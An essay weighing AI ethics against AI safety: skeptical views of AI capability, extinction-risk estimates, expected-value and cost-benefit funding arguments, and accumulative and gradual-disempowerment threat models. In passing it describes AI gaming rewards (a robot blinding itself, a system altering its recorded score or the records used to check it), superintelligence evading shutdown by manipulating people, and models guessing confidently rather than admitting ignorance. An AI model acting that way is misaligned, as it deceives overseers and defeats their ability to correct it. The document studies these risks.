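People's views on which harms deserve money and effort depend heavily on what they think AI can do. Suppose a hospital wants a chatbot to advise patients. Someone who considers chatbots unreliable text predictors will worry that the hospital has believed exaggerated marketing and that patients will trust bad advice. Someone who expects later versions to outperform doctors, programmers and scientists may share that worry, but will also ask whether people could still correct or stop such systems. The first person sees little need to ask this, because a system that gets medication doses wrong seems unlikely to escape human control.

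### Language models as "stochastic parrots"

The best-known source of the skeptical view is *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), the paper that Google ordered Timnit Gebru to retract in 2020. It describes a language model as a system that learns to predict which words fit with the words around them. It argues that language pairs form (letters and sounds) with meaning, and that a model cannot learn meaning from training data that contain only form. It calls the model a "stochastic parrot" because the model strings together pieces of text according to how likely they are to occur together.

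Readers see meaning in a machine's text anyway, because people understand each other partly by working out what a speaker believes and intends, and they read the machine's text the same way out of habit. This can be dangerous when the text is wrong. Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after software translated "good morning" in his Arabic Facebook post as "attack them" in Hebrew. Bender and colleagues expected such errors to become harder to notice as models produced longer and more fluent passages.

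The paper by Bender and colleagues makes claims about both meaning and performance, which need different evidence. Whether a model understands a question is partly a philosophical matter, but anyone can check whether it answers correctly. On performance, the paper cites experiments in which researchers removed superficial clues from language tests and found that models had been relying on them. It concludes that a large model could "cheat its way through tests" of understanding.

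This was good evidence about the models of the time, but a system can perform a task well without understanding it. A chess program can beat grandmasters without knowing what a game is. Bender and colleagues accepted that models could succeed at any task that can be solved by manipulating linguistic form, and nobody knew how many tasks that included. Someone could agree with all their claims about meaning and still fear a model that is good at finding security flaws. Companies now also train models by rewarding correct answers and successful actions, so it has become less accurate to describe them as systems that only learn to predict text.

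### Products that do not work

Another skeptical argument concerns products rather than language. In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue that people who debate AI's dangers too often assume that AI works. In Michigan, for example, an algorithm called MIDAS falsely flagged more than 20,000 people for unemployment fraud. One of them, Brian Russell, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him.

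They direct this criticism at AI ethics as well as AI safety. Auditors of hiring software, for example, mostly check whether a tool meets the "four-fifths rule", under which a tool that selects 50% of men should select at least 40% of women. They rarely check whether the tool can tell who would be good at the job, so software that picked applicants at random would pass.

Raji and colleagues started with a database of more than 800 incidents and controversies and kept 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which a failure of the technology had caused the harm. They sorted the failures into four groups:

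- Impossible tasks, such as inferring from a face whether someone is a criminal.
- Engineering failures, such as poor design or missing safety features.
- Failures after deployment, when the system meets unfamiliar conditions or someone attacks it.
- Communication failures, when a seller exaggerates what the product can do.

The collection includes only cases in which something had gone wrong, so it can't show how often AI products fail. It does show that they fail in many ways and that buyers sometimes overlook the failures. New York's transit authority, for example, continued with a facial recognition program after a pilot with a reported error rate of 100%.

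Raji and colleagues call the fear of losing control of AI "extremely premature", because a system must work before it can work too well. This is the weakest part of their argument. Loss of control requires a capable system, which is different from one that reliably does what its owners want. A cleaning robot that disables its own vision to avoid seeing a mess is failing at its job, but it is good at getting its reward. The failures of a fraud detector are also little evidence about a general-purpose model built ten years later.

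Work on AI safety has since adopted the stronger part of the argument. The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024) reprints the four groups and warns that people who misunderstand what a product can do may rely on it too much.

Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna combined the arguments about language and products in their book *The AI Con* (2025). Their publisher, Penguin, says in its description that computers will "definitely not" soon be better than humans at everything. Bender and Hanna see such predictions as hype that helps companies take people's data and replace meaningful work with worse jobs. Next Big Idea Club's *Beyond the Hype* summarizes their claim that AI's promoters use imitations of medical care and tutoring to cut people off from real services. People also remotely drive some vehicles that companies advertise as fully automated.

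If Bender and Hanna are right, it makes sense to stop buying AI products. In Cosmic Log's *How to hold the line against AI hype* (2025), they recommend making fun of inflated claims and practicing "strategic refusal", which means declining to use AI products or supply data for them. They praise union contracts that let members refuse to work with synthetic media. Ridicule suits the claim that a product can detect criminals by their faces, but it is a poor way to find out whether a less absurd claim is true. The argument about jobs doesn't depend on the products being bad, because an employer can also use a good system to make work worse.

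### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also became known for criticizing AI products that don't work, in their book *AI Snake Oil* (2024). But in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, they accept that AI will become far more advanced. They expect it to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, with people in control throughout.

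Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to be slow because a new model has to pass through several stages before it changes much. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people learn to use the products, and organizations and laws adapt. Better models speed up only some of these stages. In their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, they write that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used its "thinking" models on any given day almost a year after their release. American air traffic control still runs on technology from the middle of the 20th century, although the drawbacks of the delay are obvious. A laboratory breakthrough is therefore not evidence against their view, nor is a disappointing model evidence for it.

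They also think people can control AI without first solving alignment. A company can audit a system, monitor it and limit its access, much as it would protect itself against a careless or dishonest employee. They regard superintelligence as incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition. A review in Jotwell points out that their case against drastic measures to prevent superintelligence gives no reason to oppose laws on deepfakes or job losses.

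"AI as Normal Technology," by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, predicts that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections. It argues that these events depend so much on chance that good human forecasters are already close to the best anyone can do. It makes the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. Most of the paper's argument is hard to test within a few years, but the forecasting prediction is easier to check.

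### The reply from AI safety

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. The group's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that Narayanan and Kapoor pay too much attention to cautious institutions. A hospital may spend years deciding whether to buy a program that predicts sepsis, while its doctors consult ChatGPT on their own. The group cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis. The two sides disagree about how fast AI is spreading partly because they count different uses.

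The AI Futures Project cares most about adoption inside AI companies, which can use their own models immediately. If those models help build better ones, which then do the same, progress could accelerate sharply in a process called recursive self-improvement. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a better model still needs information from the outside world, which it can get only through slow and expensive experiments, such as drug trials. Self-driving cars took more than two decades of such learning. The AI Futures Project points out that a teenager learns to drive in months, so the delay may come from how inefficiently today's systems learn, which could change.

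The two groups also disagree about control. The AI Futures Project thinks audits and monitoring will work while AI is about as capable as people, but fail once it is much more capable. It compares this with computer security, where a good password stops ordinary criminals but not a determined national intelligence agency.

*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by the AI researchers Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, argues for waiting to see who is right. They call today's AI impressive but extinction very unlikely, because AI depends on people to mine metals, run power plants and build chips. A machine that could do without us would need automated versions of all these industries, and people would notice these being developed and could intervene.

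The opposing argument is that waiting for proof may leave too little time to prepare. If safeguards take four years to build and the danger becomes obvious only two years ahead, anyone who waits until then will be two years late. The AI Futures Project compares this to March 2020, when some commentators saw COVID-19 spreading exponentially in Wuhan and expected a pandemic, while others thought that too speculative because such disasters are rare. By the time the skeptics had proof, there was much less time to prepare. The AI Futures Project admits that it picked an example in which the alarm was justified. It argues only that uncertainty is no reason to act as if we were safe, which doesn't settle how much to spend on preparing or what to do.

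Some warning signs that people said they would wait for have now appeared. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago he and his most skeptical colleagues would have named two: AI agents escaping and conspiring to hack websites, and AI solving major mathematical problems. He complains that people dismiss each sign once it arrives and name another. This criticism doesn't apply to Richards and colleagues, because AI still relies on people for its power and chips.

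### Predictions that failed

Mathematics has produced the clearest evidence against the skeptics. In the few months up to October 2026, OpenAI published hundreds of results found by AI, many on problems that leading mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. *I Know Why the Mathematicians Weep* (Thompson, 2026) quotes Hugo Duminil-Copin, who won the Fields Medal in 2022: "They have annihilated my field of research." In November Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

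Nobody can solve an open problem by picking up clues from a badly designed test, so "cheating" does not explain these results. Bender and colleagues could still maintain that the models understand nothing, since a proof checker checks only form, which makes mathematics an ideal subject for a machine that manipulates form. But if manipulating form is enough to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a lack of understanding does little to limit what such machines can do.

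Forecasters in AI safety were surprised too. In November 2025, Asterisk published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement by Narayanan, Kapoor and three *AI 2027* forecasters. All five expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. For mathematics, that forecast proved wrong within a year, unless "independently" also requires the AI to choose its own problems.

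### Skeptical claims that survive

The same five people agreed that AI might still be unable to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029. Many tasks have a long list of rare complications, and a system that handles most of them can still fail badly at the rest. In February 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan announced a paper in AI as Normal Technology that measures the gap between capability and reliability.

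Confident guessing is one such failure. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models, gave them factual questions and counted how often they guessed instead of admitting that they did not know. It reported in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly. A month earlier, the firm had found a rate of 4% for one of Google's Gemini 4 models. Such guessing is therefore avoidable, but a buyer who picks one of the most capable models may still get one that guesses often. Raji and colleagues' advice to check whether a product works before discussing anything else remains sound.

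Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about slow effects has also held up fairly well in software. Programmer Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes how Claude translated about 535,000 lines of code into another programming language in 11 days, with one engineer supervising. Yet MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports a study in which AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, had a similar result with a forecast he wrote in 2021. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, his predictions about the technology were eerily accurate, but he conceded that those about its effects on society were mostly wrong.

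### Forecasts that remain disputed

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting is close to failing. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* compares ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI systems on questions from May to August 2026. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, after leading by 20 points in spring 2025. A tie is still consistent with the prediction, because if good forecasters are already near the limit, AI should catch up with them and then stop improving. The prediction will be wrong if AI pulls clearly ahead.

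The larger dispute is over recursive self-improvement. *AI 2027* at first seemed too optimistic about the speed of progress. Its forecasters later estimated that AI was advancing about 65% as fast as they had predicted, according to a post on Second Thoughts from the first half of 2026. They also estimated that AI was speeding up AI research by only 17% of the predicted amount, which the post treats as the more important figure.

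Later evidence favors them. OpenAI published figures in November on how well its models predict text, and METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that the models' error had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the previous four years. In *TasteVal* (2026), Jaffe and Sherburn tested Claude on eight open-ended research tasks. Claude used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of 24 human experts, although a separate coding agent ran the experiments. These results show that AI can speed up parts of AI research, but not that the process will continue without people or that faster research will soon change the rest of the economy.

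The forecasters also disagree with each other about dates. In the joint statement, three forecasters from *AI 2027* gave median estimates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for AI that can do virtually everything people can do, but faster and more cheaply. Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. All five agreed that if such AI arrived within ten years, it would not be a normal technology.

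### Whether critics changed their minds

None of the leading critics in AI ethics appear to have changed their positions because of the events of 2026. Gebru was still telling Duran in November that "magical machine gods don't exist". Later that month the technology critic Audrey Watters gave a talk, *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (2026), that rejected even Narayanan and Kapoor's label. Aaronson did change his mind, but he came from academic computer science and had already worked on AI safety.

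Narayanan has shifted his position slightly on recursive self-improvement. In 2025 he and Kapoor wrote that AI researchers were nowhere close to it, though they admitted that achieving it would make their thesis more likely to be wrong. In July 2026, Narayanan (2026) told a machine learning conference in *What will be left for us to work on?* that people should take the possibility seriously, but that he was "not particularly losing sleep over it". He does not expect a single laboratory breakthrough to put everyone out of work.

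## Weighing certain harms now against uncertain catastrophe

How seriously people should take a possibility like recursive self-improvement depends on how they weigh a danger that may never arrive against harms that AI systems already cause. People in AI safety often compare the two by expected value, multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. For example, a lottery ticket with a 1% chance of winning $1,000 has an expected value of $10.

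### Two imaginary programs

Program A is certain to save 1,000 lives, perhaps by fixing software that gives poor patients bad advice. Program B costs the same and slightly lowers the chance that AI kills all 8.2 billion people now alive. If B lowers that chance by Δ, it saves Δ × 8.2 billion lives in expectation. The programs are equally good when

Δ × 8,200,000,000 = 1,000

This gives a Δ of about 1.2 in ten million, and any larger reduction makes B the better choice. The calculation doesn't count future generations, so someone who rejects longtermism gets the same answer.

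Many people in AI ethics would say A's beneficiaries should count for more because they are worse off than most. If each of them counts three times, B has to match 3,000 lives, and the threshold rises to about 3.7 in ten million. But a catastrophe would kill badly-off people too. If half of humanity also counts three times, the threshold falls back to about 1.8 in ten million. Even if each of A's beneficiaries counts a hundred times and everyone else counts once, the threshold rises only to about 1.2 in 100,000.

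But nobody can measure a reduction that small. If the risk without program B is 5%, detecting a drop of 1.2 in ten million by the usual statistical standards would require about 50 trillion copies of the world with the program and as many without it.

Supporters of B therefore have to estimate the reduction from other guesses. They might guess that the risk is 5% and that B removes one part in 100,000 of it, which is a reduction of 5 in ten million. B is then the better choice even with the triple weight. If the risk is only 0.4%, the same program reduces it by 0.4 in ten million and is the worse choice even without the weight.

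### The probabilities people give

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI is one of the largest surveys of AI researchers, and Katja Grace has led it four times since 2016, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The table shows the survey's 2023 results alongside other estimates. The superforecasters in the table have a good record of predicting events up to two years ahead.

| Who answered | What they estimated | Median |
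|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers | AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent, severe disempowerment | 5% |
| 655 other AI researchers | The same, within 100 years | 5% |
| 661 other AI researchers | Human inability to control AI causes the same outcome | 10% |
| AI specialists in a 2022 tournament | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters in the same tournament | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
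| College graduates, asked for a percentage | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 2% |
| College graduates, asked for odds | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 1 in 30 million |

The researchers disagreed more than the medians show. In the first group, the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%. The answers were also inconsistent across versions of the question. The median probability for such a disaster caused by losing control of AI was twice the median for one caused by AI in any way, even though the second category includes the first. Different people answered each version, but the samples were large, so the wording probably explains much of the difference.

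Wording mattered far more to the college graduates. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, first asked them for percentages. In a follow-up survey, it listed some unlikely events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". The median estimate fell by a factor of 600,000. The new question changed both the format and the examples, so we can't tell which lowered the estimates. In a discussion below the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, an employee expected a smaller effect on specialists, since most had already thought about the subject. That is plausible, but nobody in the discussion mentioned testing it.

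The tournament gave specialists and superforecasters four months to persuade each other and paid them for doing it well. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views. There are reasons to doubt both groups' forecasts. About 42% of the experts, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had been to an effective altruism meetup, so the experts may have included unusually many people who already worried about extinction. After 38 of the shorter-term questions had been resolved, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reported that participants had underestimated progress in AI, especially the superforecasters. The superforecasters' low estimates of extinction risk may have rested partly on expecting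 slower progress, although someone can misjudge AI test scores and still be right about extinction.

Some people in AI safety now give much higher estimates, such as Evan Hubinger's of more than 10% within a decade. In November, Kauk put the survey's first question to 241 language models for *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026). Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The answers are not independent, because the models learned from much of the same text, probably including the surveys. The models' explanations referred to experts, forecasters or polls 18% of the time. Kauk warns that chatbots' answers may suggest a consensus about AI risk that does not exist among people.

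### Made-up numbers and the burden of proof

Critics can reasonably say that such figures are made up, and that multiplying them by 8.2 billion makes them look scientific but no more reliable.

The philosopher Huw Price thinks this objection asks for something that decision-makers rarely have. *Big bang, low bar* (Price 2024) discusses the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after engineers had warned against launching in the cold. NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. Neither group had a long series of launches to count, but they had to decide whether to launch whether or not they used rough estimates. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, which is close to the engineers' estimate.

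However, the engineers knew the shuttle's parts and could test them, but nobody can yet test a superintelligent AI. Price's reply shows that rough estimates can be worth using. It does not show that the estimates for AI are as good as the engineers'.

Price also answers people who want proof of the danger before they worry about it. He argues that how much evidence we should demand depends on how bad a mistake would be. An emergency room treats many people who turn out not to have had a heart attack, because sending home someone who has had one is much worse. A criminal court demands strong evidence and lets some guilty people go to avoid convicting innocent ones. If AI could kill everyone, wrongly dismissing the danger would be far worse than investigating a false alarm. Price concludes that people who want to set the concern aside carry the heavier burden of proof, even if they are experts.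 He thinks *Nature*'s editors ignored this when they dismissed warnings of extinction as "fearmongering" in 2023.

AI ethics researchers can use the same principle. The Dutch tax authorities should have demanded strong evidence before accusing anyone of fraud, because a false accusation can ruin a family. Price's argument is also more useful for showing that a danger deserves investigation than for deciding how much to spend on it.

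### Tiny chances of enormous stakes

Price suggests commercial flying as a crude guide to how safe AI should be. Airlines have about one serious accident per 10 million flights, and he would accept no higher risk from a technology that could kill everyone. Hardly anyone could prove that a new technology is that safe, which leads to a well-known objection to expected value.

In the thought experiment philosophers call Pascal's mugging, a stranger with no weapon asks for your wallet and promises to use magic powers to save a trillion lives in return. You think there is only a one in a billion chance that the stranger is telling the truth. The expected value of handing over the wallet is still 1,000 lives, and if you hesitate, the stranger can promise more. Anyone who strictly follows expected value will spend their life obeying whoever makes the biggest threats and promises. Something must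 be wrong with this reasoning, but philosophers disagree about what it is.

Price accepts the objection in general but says it doesn't apply to AI, because the probabilities people give are far from tiny. This is true of the total risk, and a government that believed there was a 5% chance of catastrophe could reasonably try to prevent it. The complaint about made-up numbers is also somewhat weaker at that level, since the risk would still be 1 in 200 if the estimate were ten times too high. Neither answer helps much if the superforecasters are right and the risk is also hard to reduce.

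The objection also applies to program B alone, because B changes the probability by only about one in ten million. Its defenders can answer that the same is true of most small contributions to a large effort. If 100,000 programs each lower the risk by one in ten million, together they lower it by one percentage point, and someone who rejects each program because its effect is tiny has to reject them all. This answer works only if the small effects are real, and a mugger gives no evidence that he will keep his promise.

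### Duties to people AI systems already harm

Tripling the value assigned to A's beneficiaries treats justice as a question of how much each life counts. For many people in AI ethics, justice instead concerns what wrongdoers owe the people they have wronged. The Dutch tax authorities owe compensation to the families they falsely accused even if the money would do more good in alignment research, just as someone who breaks a neighbor's window owes the neighbor a repair even if the money would do more good at a charity.

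A supporter of expected value can accept all of this. Whoever did the wrong owes the debt, and a foundation that has wronged nobody is still free to spend its money where it does the most good. Justice can also be a reason to work on preventing catastrophe. A company that exposes everyone on Earth to a serious chance of death without their consent arguably wrongs them, even if they all survive.

Governments are the hard case because they both harm people with AI systems and pay for protection against disasters. A welfare agency whose software wrongly cuts off benefits has a duty to fix it, whatever else the government could buy with the money. That duty would be the same whether the risk of extinction were 0.5% or 5%. Most people would set aside some duties in an extreme emergency, but fixing one agency's software rarely keeps a government from preventing a catastrophe.

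### Whether anything lowers the risk

A high risk is also no reason to fund a program that does not reduce it. Suppose B has a 60% chance of lowering the risk by 3 in ten million and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount, perhaps because its research also makes AI more capable. Then its expected reduction is

0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 3 = 0.6 in ten million

This is half of what B needs to match A. The worry is realistic, and people in AI safety already disagree about whether Anthropic has made the world safer by building powerful models.

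The best reply is that doing nothing has uncertain effects too, and some work is much less likely to backfire than other work. Testing whether safeguards hold, for example, is less likely to speed up AI than training a larger model to study it.

The philosopher David Thorstad worries about side effects on people now alive. In a 2024 blog post that Swoboda and colleagues summarize, he makes the distraction argument and adds that political leaders use talk of existential risk to hide their failure to deal with AI's present problems. In the example, such effects count against program B. If promoting B indirectly causes 1,000 deaths, B has to save 2,000 lives in expectation to match A, and its threshold doubles to about 2.4 in ten million. That is still too small to change the mind of anyone who trusts the arithmetic. Thorstad also worries that the same talk can inflame an arms race between countries.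 This objection is more damaging because a race could raise the risk that B is supposed to lower, in which case B could not meet any threshold.

Critics such as Richards and colleagues also expect that people could still intervene later. Swoboda and colleagues reply that a superintelligent system could get around later measures, such as switching it off, by earning its own money or manipulating people. If so, the useful opportunities to intervene come before anyone builds such a system, which is an argument for working on the problem early. This argument won't persuade Narayanan and Kapoor, who don't expect such a system.

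### The case from ordinary cost-benefit analysis

Governments already compare costs with small changes in the risk of death when they set rules for cars and pollution. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply the same method to nuclear war, pandemics and AI. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people, and they propose a package of US measures that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years. They assume that it would lower the chance of a catastrophe in that decade by 0.1 percentage points. The calculation goes as follows:

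1. The world has fewer than 9 billion people, so each American's risk of death falls by at least 5/9 of 0.1 points, or about 0.055 points.
2. For 330 million Americans, that comes to 181,500 lives saved in expectation.
3. The lowest value that the US Department of Transportation uses for saving a life is about $7 million, which makes the benefit worth $1.27 trillion.
4. Benefits that arrive later count for less. At a discount of 7% a year for ten years, $646 billion remains.

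The package passes comfortably, even though the calculation excludes everyone outside the United States. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive. Shulman and Thornley prefer this argument to the longtermist one, which they think "overshoots". Longtermism could justify cutting pensions and medical care to pay for underground refuges, and no democratic government could keep doing that.

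The estimate that the package would lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points is the weak part of the argument. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a huge set of worlds that differ in all the ways we are unsure about, and they find it plausible that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one world in 1,000. This clarifies the guess but gives no evidence for it. The package is also mostly about pandemics, with at most $10 billion going to AI, so the AI part may not be worth the money even if the whole package is. By the same method, spending $10 billion on AI is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by about 1.5 in 100,000. That seems a small reduction if the risk is several percent, but nobody can check whether a given program achieves it.

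In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) models a person who can consume their income or spend part of it to reduce a one-time risk of extinction from AI. In his main example, the risk is 1%, spending can remove at most half of it, and the danger comes in ten years. If the person places no value on future generations, the best choice is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year, which Jones finds stunning. The result is so large because US agencies value a life at around $10 million, about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year.

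The model also shows when to spend nothing. This happens roughly when

ξ × T × W < 1

Here ξ is the share of the removable risk that a full year's GDP would eliminate, T is the number of years until the danger, and W is what people would pay to eliminate all the removable risk, measured in years of income. In the main example, their product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so spending is worthwhile. If the risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, W is ten times smaller, the product falls to 0.3, and the best amount to spend is zero. Superforecasters put the risk at 0.38% by 2100, or about 0.05% per decade if it is spread evenly. Someone who accepts their estimate and the rest of Jones's main example should spend nothing.

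Jones ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen values, including risks between 0% and 2%. Spending at least 1% of GDP was best in 65% of the runs, and spending nothing was best in 33%. When he let the risk go as high as 10%, the share of runs with no spending fell to 13%. A higher risk thus makes even fairly ineffective measures worth trying, though not useless ones. But Jones had to choose the range for effectiveness himself, because there are no data on how much a given amount of spending reduces the risk. His results are good evidence that people don't have to be longtermists to want to spend heavily on AI risk, but they don't show whether any particular program works.

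### Where the next dollar does the most

Even if catastrophe is the larger problem, a donor's next dollar shouldn't necessarily go to AI safety. The choice depends on marginal value, meaning the good that one more dollar would do. The first audit of a welfare agency's software may find an error that affects thousands of families, while the tenth may find almost nothing. Effective altruists therefore look for neglected problems, because good opportunities probably remain where few people are working.

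This way of thinking can favor either field. One per cent of US GDP is about $280 billion a year, and philanthropic funding for AI safety is well under a hundredth of that, which makes AI safety look badly neglected. But AI ethics gets much less philanthropic money, so it looks even more neglected. The comparison also depends on resources other than money, such as legal protection. People harmed by hiring software can sue under discrimination laws that have existed for decades, whereas no court can compensate anyone after an extinction. But poor people whom a government has wrongly accused of fraud may have legal rights and still be unable to pay a lawyer.

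Suppose that doubling a field's budget achieves the same share of its goals whatever the budget was before. Money is then best divided between two fields in proportion to their importance, and a small donor should give to whichever field has less than its share. Coefficient Giving alone expects to commit about ten times as much to AI safety in 2026 as the Humanity AI coalition spends in an average year. On these rough figures, the next dollar should go to AI safety only if its goals are more than ten times as important as those of AI ethics. Many people in AI safety would say they are, because 8.2 billion lives are at stake. Someone who puts the risk near the superforecasters' estimate, or doubts that money can reduce it, could apply the same rule and give the dollar to AI ethics.

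## Whether present harms and catastrophe have the same causes

Dividing money between AI ethics and AI safety assumes that the two fields do different jobs. If present harms and catastrophes had the same causes, the same work might prevent both, and the quarrel over priorities would matter less. People who say the causes are the same may mean any of three things:

- Same fault: the technical mistake behind a biased program could cause a catastrophe in a more powerful system. Engineers in the two fields could then share methods.
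- Accumulation: present harms could add up until society collapses or people lose control of it. Fixing them would then be a way of preventing catastrophe.
- Same institutions: the companies and incentives behind today's harms could also produce a catastrophe. Both fields would then have reason to want the same laws.

### The same fault at different scales

US health systems use commercial software to pick out patients with complex needs who should get extra help. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a widely used program that gave each patient a risk score, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. According to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, patients above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, and those above the 55th got a referral.

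Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients to whom the program gave the same score. The program predicted the cost of a patient's care rather than how ill the patient was, and health systems spend less on Black patients because those patients have less access to care. Correcting the disparity would raise Black patients' share of those who get extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The designers had sensible reasons for using cost. Many data sets include it and it needs no cleaning, as Ziad Obermeyer explained in Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, and sicker patients do tend to cost more. The trouble is that

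cost = need × spending per unit of need

Suppose health systems spend $1,000 per unit of need on white patients and $800 on Black patients, and a program selects patients whose predicted spending is at least $8,000. A white patient then qualifies with 8 units of need, but a Black patient must have 10. Predicting spending more accurately would not help, because spending itself understates Black patients' need relative to white patients'.

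AI safety researchers worry that designers will make the same mistake of measuring something other than what they want, as with the cleaning robot that disables its own vision so that it won't find any messes.

The two cases are otherwise different. The health-care program had no goals and took no actions; it produced a number that people acted on. A system that games its reward searches for actions that raise the reward, and a more capable system finds more of them. A weak system that can find only legitimate ways to earn reward will do the task as intended, but a stronger one may find that it can earn more by altering the recorded score.

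The health-care program also did not resist correction. Its maker confirmed the bias using data on more than 3.5 million patients, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. The company and the researchers then developed a new score that combined predicted cost with predicted health. They could do this because they had separate records of patients' illnesses that the program could not change. People could not rely on this remedy with an AI system that can alter the records they use to check it.

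### Harms that add up

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh makes the best-known case for accumulation in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). The paper contrasts accumulation with the "decisive" catastrophe that AI safety researchers have traditionally feared, in which one superintelligent system with the wrong goal causes the first disruption. The disruption spreads almost everywhere because the system can reach banks, factories and power grids. Each resource the system gains helps it gain more, and nothing limits its growth the way a shortage of prey limits the number of predators.

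An accumulative catastrophe has many sources and takes much longer:

1. Different AI systems cause local problems, such as fraud, lost jobs or fake news.
2. Each problem spreads through the parts of society connected to it.
3. The problems make each other worse. For example, a government watches its citizens more closely, they resist, and it responds with more surveillance.
4. Society becomes less able to recover, until an event that it could once have survived causes a permanent collapse.

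Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and fake content has made rational public debate almost impossible. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power on three continents. Markets crash and people riot. Years of disinformation have left the public too divided to restore order, and governments busy with crises at home cannot coordinate. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

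One objection is that humanity has survived and recovered from past collapses of civilizations. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 became a global emergency. The pandemic shows that a crisis can spread fast, but the world recovered from it, so it is poor evidence that a collapse would be permanent.

Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting problems. Kasirzadeh thinks this complexity is a reason to monitor them and look for early warning signs. But she does not say where the critical thresholds lie, so nobody can yet tell whether society is approaching one.

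Her scenario also depends on a huge cyberattack, a danger that AI safety researchers already work on. Without the attack, the world of 2040 is miserable but still functioning. The scenario therefore gives more support to the idea that present harms would leave society less able to survive a catastrophe than to the idea that they would cause one.

### Losing influence without an accident

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a catastrophe that needs no attack, accident or AI system that seeks power. Their argument has six steps:

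1. Economies, governments and cultures give people much of what they want, but nothing guarantees this.
2. People keep it that way partly on purpose, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly just because these institutions need their work.
3. If AI does the work, people lose influence of both sorts.
4. Where an institution already rewards something harmful, AI systems may pursue the reward more effectively than people did.
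5. Losing influence in one area makes it harder to keep in others. Companies that profit from replacing workers, for instance, can spend the profits on lobbying.
6. In the end, people can no longer command resources or influence what happens, and they may be unable to feed themselves.

Kulveit and colleagues use coffee as an example. Most people buy it with money they earn by working, and the farmers and baristas who supply it also work for money. US consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, and payments for labor have stayed around 60% for over a century. If AI replaces workers, they lose this income, and businesses have less reason to supply what they want. A company that insists on human oversight may lose out to one that does not.

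In the milder outcome, people stay well off through investments or government payments but lose their say in what the economy produces. In the worse outcome, AI operations outbid them for land and energy. Governments could also change, because a state funded by taxes on AI profits has little incentive to represent its citizens.

All this could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner intended, so Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning individual systems is not enough. Researchers in AI ethics who study labor may recognize the early stages. But the argument depends on AI working very well, so it is hard to reconcile with the view that most AI products are a con.

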